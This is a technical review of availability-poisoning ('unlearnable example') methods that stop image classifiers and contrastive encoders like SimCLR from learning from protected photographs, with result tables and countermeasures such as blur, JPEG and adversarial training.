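A classifier that recognises a cat in every crop and colour variation is likely to give two views of the same cat similar features, and it has to give cats and trucks different ones. Both lower the InfoNCE loss. The supervised loss does not require different features for photographs of two different cats, so it can only partly replace the contrastive loss. In the earlier worked example at temperature 0.5, features that encode only the class achieve about three quarters of the possible reduction in InfoNCE.

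Wang and colleagues state this intuition as a proposition about a toy model. The features have length 1, and a linear layer $W$ with an offset turns them into $n$ outputs, one for each of $n$ equally common classes. The supervised loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs and the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The contrastive loss uses a single negative.

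If the average supervised loss $E$ is small, then with high probability the outputs for two views of one image are both close to the same label. The layer $W$ stretches every difference between features by at least its smallest singular value, $\sigma_n$, so the features of the two views must also be close. Images from different classes have outputs about $\sqrt2$ apart. Since $W$ stretches differences by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, their features must be at least about $\sqrt2/\sigma_1$ apart.

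In the limit of perfect classification, this argument gives

$$\text{average contrastive loss}\;\le\;\frac1n\log2+\frac{n-1}{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-1/\sigma_1^2}\big).$$

The first term covers the cases where the negative belongs to the same class. With ten classes and $\sigma_1=1$, the limit is 0.35, compared with 0.69 for features that encode nothing. The preprint's inequality omits the exponentials in its last step and gives 0.07 for this case. That can't be right, because if $W$ leaves the features unchanged, the loss is at least 0.31 for every pair. Restoring the exponentials gives the limit above and doesn't change the qualitative conclusion.

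The assumptions differ greatly from real training. The feature vector must have as many entries as there are classes, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The assumptions also don't match the cross-entropy loss that real classifiers use, or SimCLR's comparison of each view with about a thousand negatives. The classifier must also fit extremely well. With ten classes, the argument guarantees a distance between the classes only if $E$ is below 0.0025, while a classifier that outputs 0.1 for every class has an $E$ of 0.09. Wang and colleagues call the inequality loose.

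The proposition and the measurement both concern classifiers trained without protective noise, so they make it plausible that noise can lower both losses but don't establish it. In a more direct test, which trained SimCLR on the protected images, AUE noise reduced the contrastive loss far more than UE noise did.

### Results on other datasets

The table gives the collector's accuracy in percent for supervised training and four contrastive methods.

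| Dataset | Attack | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
| | T-AAP | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| | UT-AAP | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUE | 6.9 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| | T-AAP | 7.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AUE | 7.1 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
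| | T-AAP | 18.7 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | AUE | 8.7 | 15.0 | 20.4 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| | T-AAP | 29.8 | 43.8 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 77.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| | AUE | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| | T-AAP | 14.4 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 24.8 | 16.6 |

AUE is most useful on larger images. On Mini-ImageNet, a collector could reach 50.1% accuracy against T-AP by training with MoCo, but the best of the five training methods reaches only 20.4% against AUE. On ImageNet-100, AUE holds all five below 8%. The contrastive encoders on ImageNet-100 trained for 200 epochs rather than 1,000, though they still reached about 62 to 66% on clean images.

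The benefit is smaller on CIFAR-10. A collector who tries all five methods gets 43.3% with T-AAP, compared with 42.8% with SEP. AUE is much worse than either. Only UT-AAP, at 35.5%, clearly improves on SEP.

AUE seems to lose little protection against supervised training. Supervised models trained on AUE-protected CIFAR-10 reach 18.9% accuracy, close to the 19.9% originally reported for UE. T-AAP also matches T-AP on CIFAR-10, but on Mini-ImageNet it raises supervised accuracy from 11.5% to 29.8%. UT-AAP raises it from 9.6% to 29.7% on CIFAR-10. In these cases the collector still does best with a contrastive method, so the increase doesn't change the worst-case result.

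The noise also works when the collector uses a different network from the publisher's ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet v2. SimCLR reached 41 to 53% accuracy on data protected with AUE and 30 to 42% on data protected with T-AAP.

They also tried FixMatch, which learns from a few labelled images and assigns its own label to each remaining image when its prediction is confident enough. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 95.7% accuracy when trained on clean data, 30.0% on data protected with AUE and 18.7% on data protected with T-AAP. Labelling only part of the scraped data therefore doesn't defeat either protection.

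### Smaller noise and the time needed to make it

These protections need most of the usual noise budget. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent as the limit on each pixel changes.

| Limit | AUE, supervised | AUE, SimCLR | T-AAP, supervised | T-AAP, SimCLR | UT-AAP, supervised | UT-AAP, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 34.5 | 84.8 | 50.7 | 87.0 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| 4/255 | 28.5 | 70.1 | 19.7 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
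| 6/255 | 26.8 | 59.4 | 12.3 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 18.9 | 52.4 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 29.7 | 32.3 |

With noise limited to 2/255, SimCLR's accuracy is only four to seven points lower than with clean training. AUE still holds a supervised model to 34.5% accuracy at this level, so a publisher who tests only supervised training could conclude that the noise protects the data well. At 4/255, a collector who uses SimCLR can still reach about 60% against UT-AAP and 67 to 70% against the other two attacks.

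On one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, AUE took 2.7 hours to make the noise for CIFAR-10, and AAP took 2.2 hours. Three attacks that compute a contrastive loss took between 8.5 and 48 hours on the same card. They are slower because contrastive training needs large batches and many epochs, while AUE and AAP use batches of 128 and an ordinary classification loss.

For the 130,000 images of ImageNet-100, AUE took about 12 hours and AAP about 10 on a larger Nvidia A800 card, or around a third of a second per image. That is manageable for a fixed collection but would be harder for a social media company, because new pictures arrive all the time. Wang and colleagues expect such a company to have to update the noise periodically.

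### Mutual information and class-wise blur

MI-UE, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, pulls the features of each class together. This approach follows from a theorem about the mutual information between clean and protected features. If the protected features of each class are approximately normally distributed, an upper limit on this mutual information falls as the features within a class become less spread out. A second part of the objective pushes different classes apart so that the features don't all collapse to a single point.

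The augmented version, A-MI-UE, reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 52.8%, almost the same as with AUE. Against SimCLR, the mutual-information objective has no visible advantage over AUE's simpler loss, although the two figures come from separate papers. Against ordinary supervised training, MI-UE without the strong augmentations was the strongest attack Zhu and colleagues compared.

CUDA (2023) blurs each class differently, and it affects SimCLR even though it is made without simulating augmentations. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi generated the blur filters at random and found that stronger blur protects better. When they blurred all of CIFAR-10 with the same filter, the images remained learnable, so the protection comes from blurring the classes differently and not from the loss of detail.

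This kind of mark should survive most of SimCLR's augmentations, because every crop contains the blur and it remains visible in a grey image. Enlarging a crop does change the apparent width of the blur, which may make the classes harder to tell apart. AUE still reduced SimCLR's accuracy further, to 52.4% on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on ImageNet-100. Styborski and colleagues found 66.6% and 26.1% for CUDA, using somewhat different training settings.

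According to *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), CUDA also changes the images at least 3.8 times as much as other protections do, measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A publisher who needs the pictures to look unaltered therefore can't simply increase the blur.

In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) developed a successor, Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, to address this trade-off. They consider CUDA the most robust existing attack across supervised and self-supervised training, but call its effectiveness against self-supervised training "underwhelming". AUE also appeared in 2024, so their ranking may not include it. In their comparison, the new method did better overall than eight other attacks across both kinds of training while preserving high image quality.

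## Attacks aimed at the contrastive loss, and their effect on supervised training

AUE and AAP keep a supervised loss and use only SimCLR's augmentations. A publisher can instead make noise that directly lowers the contrastive loss. This noise damages a contrastively trained encoder far more than ordinary supervised attacks do, but it barely affects supervised training unless it also carries class information.

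### Contrastive poisoning

Contrastive poisoning (CP), from He and colleagues, applies the idea behind UE to training without labels. The publisher adjusts an encoder $f_\theta$ and the noise together to lower the contrastive loss on batches of $B$ images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\Big].$$

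$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the loss of whichever contrastive method the publisher picks, such as InfoNCE for SimCLR. Sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10 takes three steps:

1. Train the encoder for 100 batches on images with the current noise.
2. Freeze the encoder and go through another 100 batches. For each one, take five PGD steps of 0.8/255 that lower the contrastive loss.
3. Repeat both steps 600 times.

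As in AUE, the gradient runs back through the augmentations to the original pixels. For class-wise noise, the only version that needs labels, the publisher sums the gradients of all images in a class and updates one shared pattern.

MoCo and BYOL need an extra change because of their slowly updated copy of the encoder. Ordinary training sends no gradient through the copy, but the view it encodes also contains the noise. If $u$ and $v$ are the features from the encoder and its copy, the full effect of the noise on the loss is

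$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u}\frac{\partial u}{\partial\delta}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v}\frac{\partial v}{\partial\delta}.$$

The ordinary gradient contains only the first term. With sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, including both terms lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% for MoCo and from 79.9% to 59.6% for BYOL.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 encoder and a clean probe. In each row, the publisher made the noise with the same method the collector used.

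| Dataset | Method | No noise | Random noise | CP, sample-wise | CP, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8 | 90.4 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| | MoCo | 91.8 | 90.1 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| | BYOL | 92.2 | 90.7 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6 | 58.5 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

With the same kind of probe, SimCLR reached 81.5% on AP images and 91.3% on UE images, so sample-wise CP harms the encoder much more than either does. Like AP, sample-wise CP is weaker on larger images, with SimCLR keeping 70% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 49% on CIFAR-10.

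The damage carries over to other tasks, so a collector who wants a general-purpose encoder gets a poor one. He and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise CP noise, then fitted probes on clean images from other datasets. The noise lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs.

Adding sample-wise CP images to clean training data can lower SimCLR's accuracy. When a tenth of CIFAR-10 was unprotected, SimCLR reached 59.1% when trained on the full mixture but 70.6% when trained on the clean tenth alone. With a clean fifth, the figures were 72.2% and 78.6%. Class-wise CP images instead raised accuracy, to 76.5% with a clean tenth, and T-AAP images also helped.

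### Views that match because of the noise

If each image carried a faint serial number that survived cropping and colour changes, an encoder could match two views of an image by the number alone. It would then learn little else, so it would work poorly on clean images, which have no number.

CP noise seems to work by letting the encoder align views of protected images without learning to align views of clean ones. When He and colleagues trained SimCLR on CP images, the cosine distance between the features of two views (one minus their cosine similarity) was always close to 0 for protected images. For clean images it was as large as 1, the distance between unrelated directions. Both kinds of CP noise had this effect, but it was stronger for sample-wise noise, which also harms SimCLR more.

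Wang and colleagues measured alignment gaps for CP and for the supervised attacks UE and AUE. For features of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so CP's gap of 0.55 means that the cosine similarity between two clean views is on average about 0.28 lower than between two protected views. The difference is only about 0.03 for UE and about 0.14 for AUE. UE therefore lacks a pattern that still makes two views of an image match after strong augmentation. Generating the noise under those augmentations, as AUE does, produces about half of CP's effect, and the contrastive loss adds more.

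The noise may not work through alignment alone. He et al. identify alignment as the part of the loss that the noise mainly exploits, but CP also had the largest uniformity gap of the sixteen attacks that Wang et al. compared. This would also be expected if the noise acts like a serial number, because noise that differs between images helps to spread their features out, and clean images don't have it.

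He et al. also found that noise made to attack SimCLR is not linearly separable by class, unlike the noise from supervised attacks. This must refer to sample-wise noise, because class-wise noise consists of ten fixed patterns, one per class, which are easy to separate.

### Switching to another contrastive method

A collector can pick a contrastive method that the publisher did not expect. He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a clean probe.

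| Noise | Made with | SimCLR (%) | MoCo (%) | BYOL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP, sample-wise | SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| | MoCo | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| | BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| CP, class-wise | SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| | MoCo | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| | BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR damages SimCLR the most but is the least effective against the other two. Even AP protected better against both, at 80.3% and 78.6%. With a protected probe, SimCLR-made noise is also weak against BYOL, which reached 79.5% in tests by Wang and colleagues and 87.3% in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*.

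Class-wise noise transfers much better. He et al. noticed that the class-wise patterns from all three methods look like chessboards, which may be why noise made with one method works against encoders trained with another. A publisher who doesn't know the collector's method would do best with class-wise noise made with BYOL, which limits all three to about 60% accuracy.

He et al. also conclude that MoCo and BYOL are more robust than SimCLR, because the noise has to make two views match through two different encoders. Results with a protected probe don't consistently support this. Liu, Backes and Zhang found 38.4% accuracy for MoCo and 47.2% for SimCLR with sample-wise noise made using BYOL.

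### Training with labels on contrastive noise

Whether contrastive attacks work against supervised training depends on the kind of noise. The table gives supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from four papers, including *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

| Source | CP noise | No protection (%) | Made with SimCLR (%) | Made with MoCo (%) | Made with BYOL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
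| He and colleagues | Class-wise | | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Ren and colleagues | Sample-wise | 93.8 | 92.9 | 92.6 | |
| Liu, Backes and Zhang | Sample-wise | 94.6 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not stated for each entry | 95.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 11.0 |

Class-wise noise marks each image's class, so a supervised model can use it as a shortcut. Sample-wise CP noise is made without labels and helps to identify individual images, which doesn't help a model predict a class shared by thousands of images. Ren and colleagues plotted the noise in two dimensions and found the classes completely mixed.

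The supervised contrastive loss hardly rewards features that encode only the individual image, so sample-wise CP should barely affect it. Liu, Backes and Zhang found accuracies of 93.9 to 94.2% with this noise, compared with 94.8% on clean images. For the noise to work, contrastive training must also reward telling individual images apart.

A collector who has labels can therefore defeat sample-wise CP by using them, so in the worst case it offers almost no protection.

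The 11.0% in the last row doesn't fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues don't say which variant they used for it. Class-wise noise is the most likely explanation, because 11.0% is close to the 10.1% for class-wise noise made with BYOL and far from the 93.7% for sample-wise noise. But they also write that their paper focuses on sample-wise attacks, and their BYOL-made noise on CIFAR-100 looks sample-wise, since it left supervised accuracy at 74.7%, compared with 77.4% on clean images.

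Whether the noise was class-wise matters because this is the only CP entry in their comparison that works against both kinds of training. The best of five training methods reached 41.8% on it, slightly below the 42.8% for SEP. Liu, Backes and Zhang avoid class-wise noise because a collector can average the images of each class, which blurs out the photographs and leaves the shared pattern, and so remove the noise.

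### Adding a class mark to contrastive noise

Ren and colleagues keep a separate pattern for each image but push the patterns of each class together. Their attack, transferable unlearnable examples (TUE), adds a second term to the contrastive loss. For class $k$, let $c_k$ be the average noise pattern and $\sigma_k$ the average distance of the class's patterns from $c_k$. With $M$ classes, the term is

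$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{\|c_i-c_j\|_2}.$$

If the patterns in two classes each lie 1 unit from their class average and the two averages are 4 units apart, the ratio is 0.5. If all images in each class share one pattern, the ratio is 0. The publisher trains the encoder on the contrastive loss alone, then updates the noise to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_S$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the class-mark term $\mathcal{L}_S$.

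Ren and colleagues compared TUE with sample-wise CP on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The contrastive columns give the accuracy of the method named in each row, which the data publisher also used to make the noise. Ren and colleagues don't specify whether the probe was trained on clean or protected data.

| Method | CP, supervised (%) | CP, contrastive (%) | TUE, supervised (%) | TUE, contrastive (%) |
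|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.9 | 47.8 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| MoCo | 92.6 | 44.2 | 10.1 | 63.4 |
| SimSiam | 93.5 | 30.4 | 10.0 | 35.6 |

The class mark lowers supervised accuracy to chance, but it reduces protection against SimCLR and SimSiam by about 5 points and against MoCo by 19.

Like CP, TUE can fail against contrastive methods other than the one used to make the noise. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues with a protected probe, BYOL reached 79.5% accuracy on TUE noise made with SimCLR. Noise made with MoCo worked better, keeping all four contrastive methods to 60.1% or less. Noise made with SimSiam barely worked, even against SimSiam, which reached 81.8%, compared with 35.6% in the original paper. The two papers agree much more closely on CIFAR-100 (10.3% and 6.2%), so something may have gone wrong when Wang and colleagues generated the CIFAR-10 noise.

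On Mini-ImageNet, TUE made with MoCo limited supervised training to 9.8% accuracy, but SimCLR still reached 46.2%, compared with 55.3% on clean images. Most of the remaining protection on these larger images came from the class mark.

$\mathcal{L}_S$ measures the noise before any augmentation, so nothing requires the class mark to survive strong crops and colour changes. This may be why, in tests by Liu, Backes and Zhang, supervised contrastive learning reached 84.2% accuracy on TUE images while ordinary supervised training reached only 29.4%.

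A publisher who keeps adding pictures can reuse TUE's noise, because the class mark doesn't depend on the photograph. Ren and colleagues made noise for CIFAR-10 and added it to photographs of house numbers. Supervised training on those photographs reached 9.8% accuracy, compared with 27.6% when they reused UE noise in the same way. They tested reuse only with supervised training, so it is unclear whether the contrastive part of the noise would still work.

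### Alternating contrastive and supervised updates

Transferable poisoning (TP), from *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, replaces the loss of any particular contrastive method with alignment and uniformity, the two properties that such methods share. It then combines this with UE's supervised loss. Each of its 300 rounds has four stages, and each stage is one pass through the dataset:

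1. Train the encoder to lower the alignment and uniformity losses on the noisy images.
2. Update the noise to lower the same two losses.
3. Train a classifier, which shares all but its last layer with the encoder, to lower the ordinary supervised loss.
4. Update the noise to lower the supervised loss.

The noise updates use five PGD steps per batch. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 and a protected probe.

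| Dataset | Attack | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| | TP | 37.3 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 31.0 | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 75.6 | 73.2 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| | TP | 9.5 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 63.1 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 32.9 |
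| | TP | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet | None | 75.4 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| | TP | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

TP protects somewhat less well than UE against supervised training on CIFAR-10, where UE held accuracy to 18.5% in the same tests. But when data is protected with TP, the collector gains little by changing training methods.

These results are for a 2024 revision of the attack. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version, labelled TP in the earlier tables, that combined SimCLR's loss with adversarial poisoning. On data poisoned with that version, supervised training reached 14.8% accuracy and SimCLR 31.4%, but BYOL reached 61.8%.

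Simpler ways of combining the two kinds of noise work less well. Liu, Backes and Zhang tried four on CIFAR-10.

| How the publisher combines the noise | Supervised (%) | Supervised contrastive (%) | SimCLR (%) | BYOL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds UE and contrastive noise, each at half strength | 16.0 | 92.1 | 63.7 | 91.7 |
| Adds both at full strength, then clips the sum to the limit | 16.5 | 90.3 | 47.3 | 89.1 |
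| Alternates updates, but with two separate networks | 17.7 | 84.1 | 50.5 | 58.2 |
| Alternates updates, with AP in place of UE | 6.0 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| TP | 37.3 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 38.6 |

When the two kinds of noise come from unrelated networks, each may act like random noise on the other. The supervised noise still works well, but the contrastive noise becomes less effective. Replacing UE with AP creates a different problem, because AP raises a loss while the contrastive noise lowers one. A shared network lets the publisher look for patterns that lower both the supervised and contrastive losses.

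The comparison with rival attacks needs some caution. On CIFAR-100, Liu, Backes and Zhang found that SimCLR reached 55.4% on TUE images and 61.1% on AUE images, while Wang and colleagues measured 16.9% and 13.6%. Differences this large suggest that the two groups generated the noise differently. TP's lead over AUE is much smaller if AUE's results are taken from the paper that introduced it. The collector's best accuracy on CIFAR-100 is then 19.2% with AUE and 16.5% with TP. On Mini-ImageNet the figures are 20.4% and 9.3%, though the two groups prepared that dataset differently.

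TP is also slow. Generating its noise for CIFAR-10 took 15.6 hours, compared with an hour and a half for T-AAP and 13 minutes for UE on the same hardware.

### Noise without labels, and noise for many tasks

TUE, TP and class-wise CP require the publisher to know the labels, but someone protecting personal photographs may not know which classes a collector will use. Unlearnable clusters (UC), a 2023 attack, addresses this problem by applying noise to clusters of images instead of labelled classes. Wang and colleagues mention UC only as related work, and the comparisons of CP, TUE and TP leave it out, so it cannot be ranked directly against those attacks. Sample-wise CP needs no labels either, but it fails against supervised training, which shows that a label-free attack must still mark groups of images that roughly match the collector's classes.

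Collectors also train models for tasks other than classification. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) train a generator network that produces noise for any image in a single pass and learns to lower the training losses of models for several tasks. At each update, they simulate a training step on one task and check whether the changed generator also works on another. They also favor generator weights that can shift without changing the loss much, hoping the noise will still work on unfamiliar data.

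In one experiment, the generator trained only on tasks that involve outlining objects in photographs. Its noise still lowered scene recognition accuracy from 71.0% to 45.2%, while random noise lowered it to 69.4%. With a broader mix of training tasks, accuracy fell to 33.0%. The noise also seriously harmed models that locate keypoints, fill in missing parts of images and reconstruct objects in three dimensions.

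The main experiments by Qu and colleagues include no contrastive training. The closest test trained a diffusion model to generate CIFAR-10 images without labels. Its FID, an error score where lower is better, rose from 3.2 to 58.6. A diffusion model learns by removing noise from images, whereas SimCLR learns by matching two views of the same image, so the result is weak evidence about SimCLR. The method could in principle include a contrastive encoder among its training tasks, which would test whether one generator can protect against both supervised and contrastive training.

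## Recovering SimCLR accuracy with image filters and adversarial training

A collector who suspects that images carry protective noise can filter them before training, or use adversarial training to make the encoder's features hardly change when an image changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, blurring or adversarial training raises SimCLR's accuracy on images protected with AP, AUE or AAP to between 69 and 81%. A collector who has labels can get slightly higher accuracy from supervised training on JPEG-compressed images, but this advantage mostly disappears on larger photographs.

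### What the filters do to the noise

Cutout removes the noise only inside the square it erases. Wang and colleagues erased 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image. SimCLR's random crops usually discard more than that, so cutout should add little.

The collector adds fresh random noise each time an image enters training. The noise doesn't remove the protective pattern, but it makes the pattern a less reliable cue and has less effect on large shapes.

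Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose the weights in each direction are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the protective noise is a chessboard that alternates between +8 and −8 at every pixel. The noise disappears, because the neighbours cancel the centre:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 8-\tfrac14\cdot 8-\tfrac14\cdot 8=0.$$

Blurring leaves a quarter of the noise's strength if the squares are two pixels wide, and about three quarters if they are eight pixels wide. Blur therefore works best against fine patterns, and it removes only the finest detail from a photograph.

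JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, generally more coarsely for finer waves. At quality 10, which compresses images very heavily, the standard rounding steps for brightness range from 50 to 255. Noise within the 8/255 limit can change the strength of any one brightness wave by at most 64, so most fine noise rounds to zero where the photograph has little fine detail, although a uniform change in brightness can survive.

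Grayscale conversion removes only colour-based noise, and SimCLR already turns some views grey, so applying it to every image should change little. Image shortcut squeezing (ISS), a 2023 countermeasure, combines grayscale conversion with JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels.

*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents UEraser, which uses much stronger augmentations than ordinary supervised training. It distorts each image with fractal patterns, applies another random augmentation and shuffles the colour channels. It makes several versions of each image this way and trains on the one with the highest classification loss, so a shortcut helps only if it survives in all of them. Selecting that version requires labels, but a faster variant, UEraser-Lite, makes only one random version and skips the selection, so a collector can also use it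 with SimCLR.

### How adversarial contrastive training works

Adversarial contrastive training, or AdvCL, adds the collector's own noise $\eta$ to the protected images. At each step it looks for the noise that raises the contrastive loss most, then updates the encoder to lower that loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i\}\big)\Big].$$

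If $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the collector can choose $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which cancels the protection and restores the clean image. The loss on clean images therefore can't exceed the maximum in the formula, so an encoder that keeps this maximum low also does well on clean images. In practice, the collector only approximates this maximum. The argument also fails for attacks such as OPS and CUDA, which can change pixels by more than 8/255.

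The result should be an encoder whose features barely change when the pixels change slightly. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) gives this as the reason for combining the two kinds of training. Measurements by Styborski and colleagues support this expectation. Averaged over seven attacks, adversarial training raised the cosine similarity between SimCLR's features for protected and clean versions of an image from 0.86 to 0.97. But it also lowered the effective rank, which measures how many distinct directions the features use, from 60 to 23. An encoder with less varied features is probably worse at separating classes.

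Papers use the name AdvCL for more than one method. He et al. use a 2021 version that also draws on high-frequency image components and automatically generated labels. The other two papers that report AdvCL results cite a simpler 2020 method.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested countermeasures with a ResNet-18, using a protected probe for SimCLR. The publisher made the TUE noise with SimCLR. All figures are accuracies in percent.

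| Training | Countermeasure | T-AP | T-AAP | UT-AAP | AUE | TUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None | 48.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 | 52.4 | 48.1 |
| | Cutout | 49.2 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| | Random noise | 66.4 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 60.5 | 70.0 |
| | Blur | 75.5 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 79.3 |
| | AdvCL | 78.8 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| Supervised | None | 9.5 | 9.2 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 10.6 |
| | Grayscale | 11.4 | 9.1 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
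| | JPEG | 84.6 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| | UEraser-Max | 80.2 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| | Adversarial training | 81.0 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 81.7 |

Cutout changes SimCLR's accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Blur raises it by 17 to 47 points, even with a 3-by-3-pixel kernel. AUE resists blur best, which is surprising because its noise varies sharply from pixel to pixel. Perhaps the blurred noise, though weaker, still marks each class consistently enough for the encoder to use.

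Random noise helps less than blur for every attack. The noise's strength is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give 8/255 as the variance. That would make the standard deviation about 45/255, but they may have meant a standard deviation of 8/255.

Supervised training on JPEG-compressed images beats the best SimCLR result by 2 to 6 points on all five attacks, so a collector who has labels and is willing to compress the images gains no accuracy against them by switching to SimCLR. UEraser-Max, the strongest version of UEraser, does better than JPEG on TUE and UT-AAP but much worse on AUE.

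### What a countermeasure costs and how much noise it leaves

Accuracy after a countermeasure can be low because some of the noise still works, or because the countermeasure itself makes images harder to learn from. Applying the countermeasure to clean images measures the second effect separately. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang ran this test with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. Accuracies are in percent.

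| Countermeasure | Clean images | UE | T-AP | T-AAP | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 88.8 | 75.3 | 42.9 | 35.4 |
| Random noise | 90.5 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 59.1 | 40.3 |
| Cutout | 92.6 | 89.6 | 57.5 | 52.9 | 33.3 |
| Blur | 91.3 | 88.2 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| AdvCL | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 72.4 |

The first row uses the SimCLR results from the paper's main comparison, because the undefended row of its defence table repeats BYOL's results for the protected images. The table above omits TUE because the two baselines for it are 47.5% and 88.3%, which makes it unclear whether blur, at 87.0%, helped. The T-AP results are also odd, because random noise and cutout seem to lower accuracy by 13 to 18 points, whereas they raised it in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The gains from blur on T-AAP and TP are large with either baseline.

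Blur has no measurable effect on accuracy for clean images, since the gain of a tenth of a point is well within chance. On T-AP images, accuracy after blur is still 13 points below the clean result, so some of the noise remains effective. AdvCL lowers accuracy on clean images by ten points, but T-AP then lowers it by only two more.

This also explains why AdvCL gives such similar results for different attacks in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Most of those results are within three points of 81%, which is roughly its accuracy on clean images in the table above, so even removing the protection completely couldn't raise accuracy much further.

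A collector often won't know which attack the publisher used. Blur is the safer first choice because it does little harm if the images are clean or protected with UE, whereas AdvCL would lower accuracy on UE images by about eight points. Against AUE, however, AdvCL is the better choice because it recovers 12 points more than blur.

JPEG involves a similar trade-off in supervised training. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) reports these accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10:

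| JPEG quality | Clean images | UE | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 94.6 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| 50 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 77.7 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 84.2 |

At quality 10, UE and REM lower accuracy by at most about a point compared with clean images at the same quality, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the compression. Compression at quality 50 reduces accuracy less but leaves more of the noise. It works better than quality 10 against UE but worse against REM.

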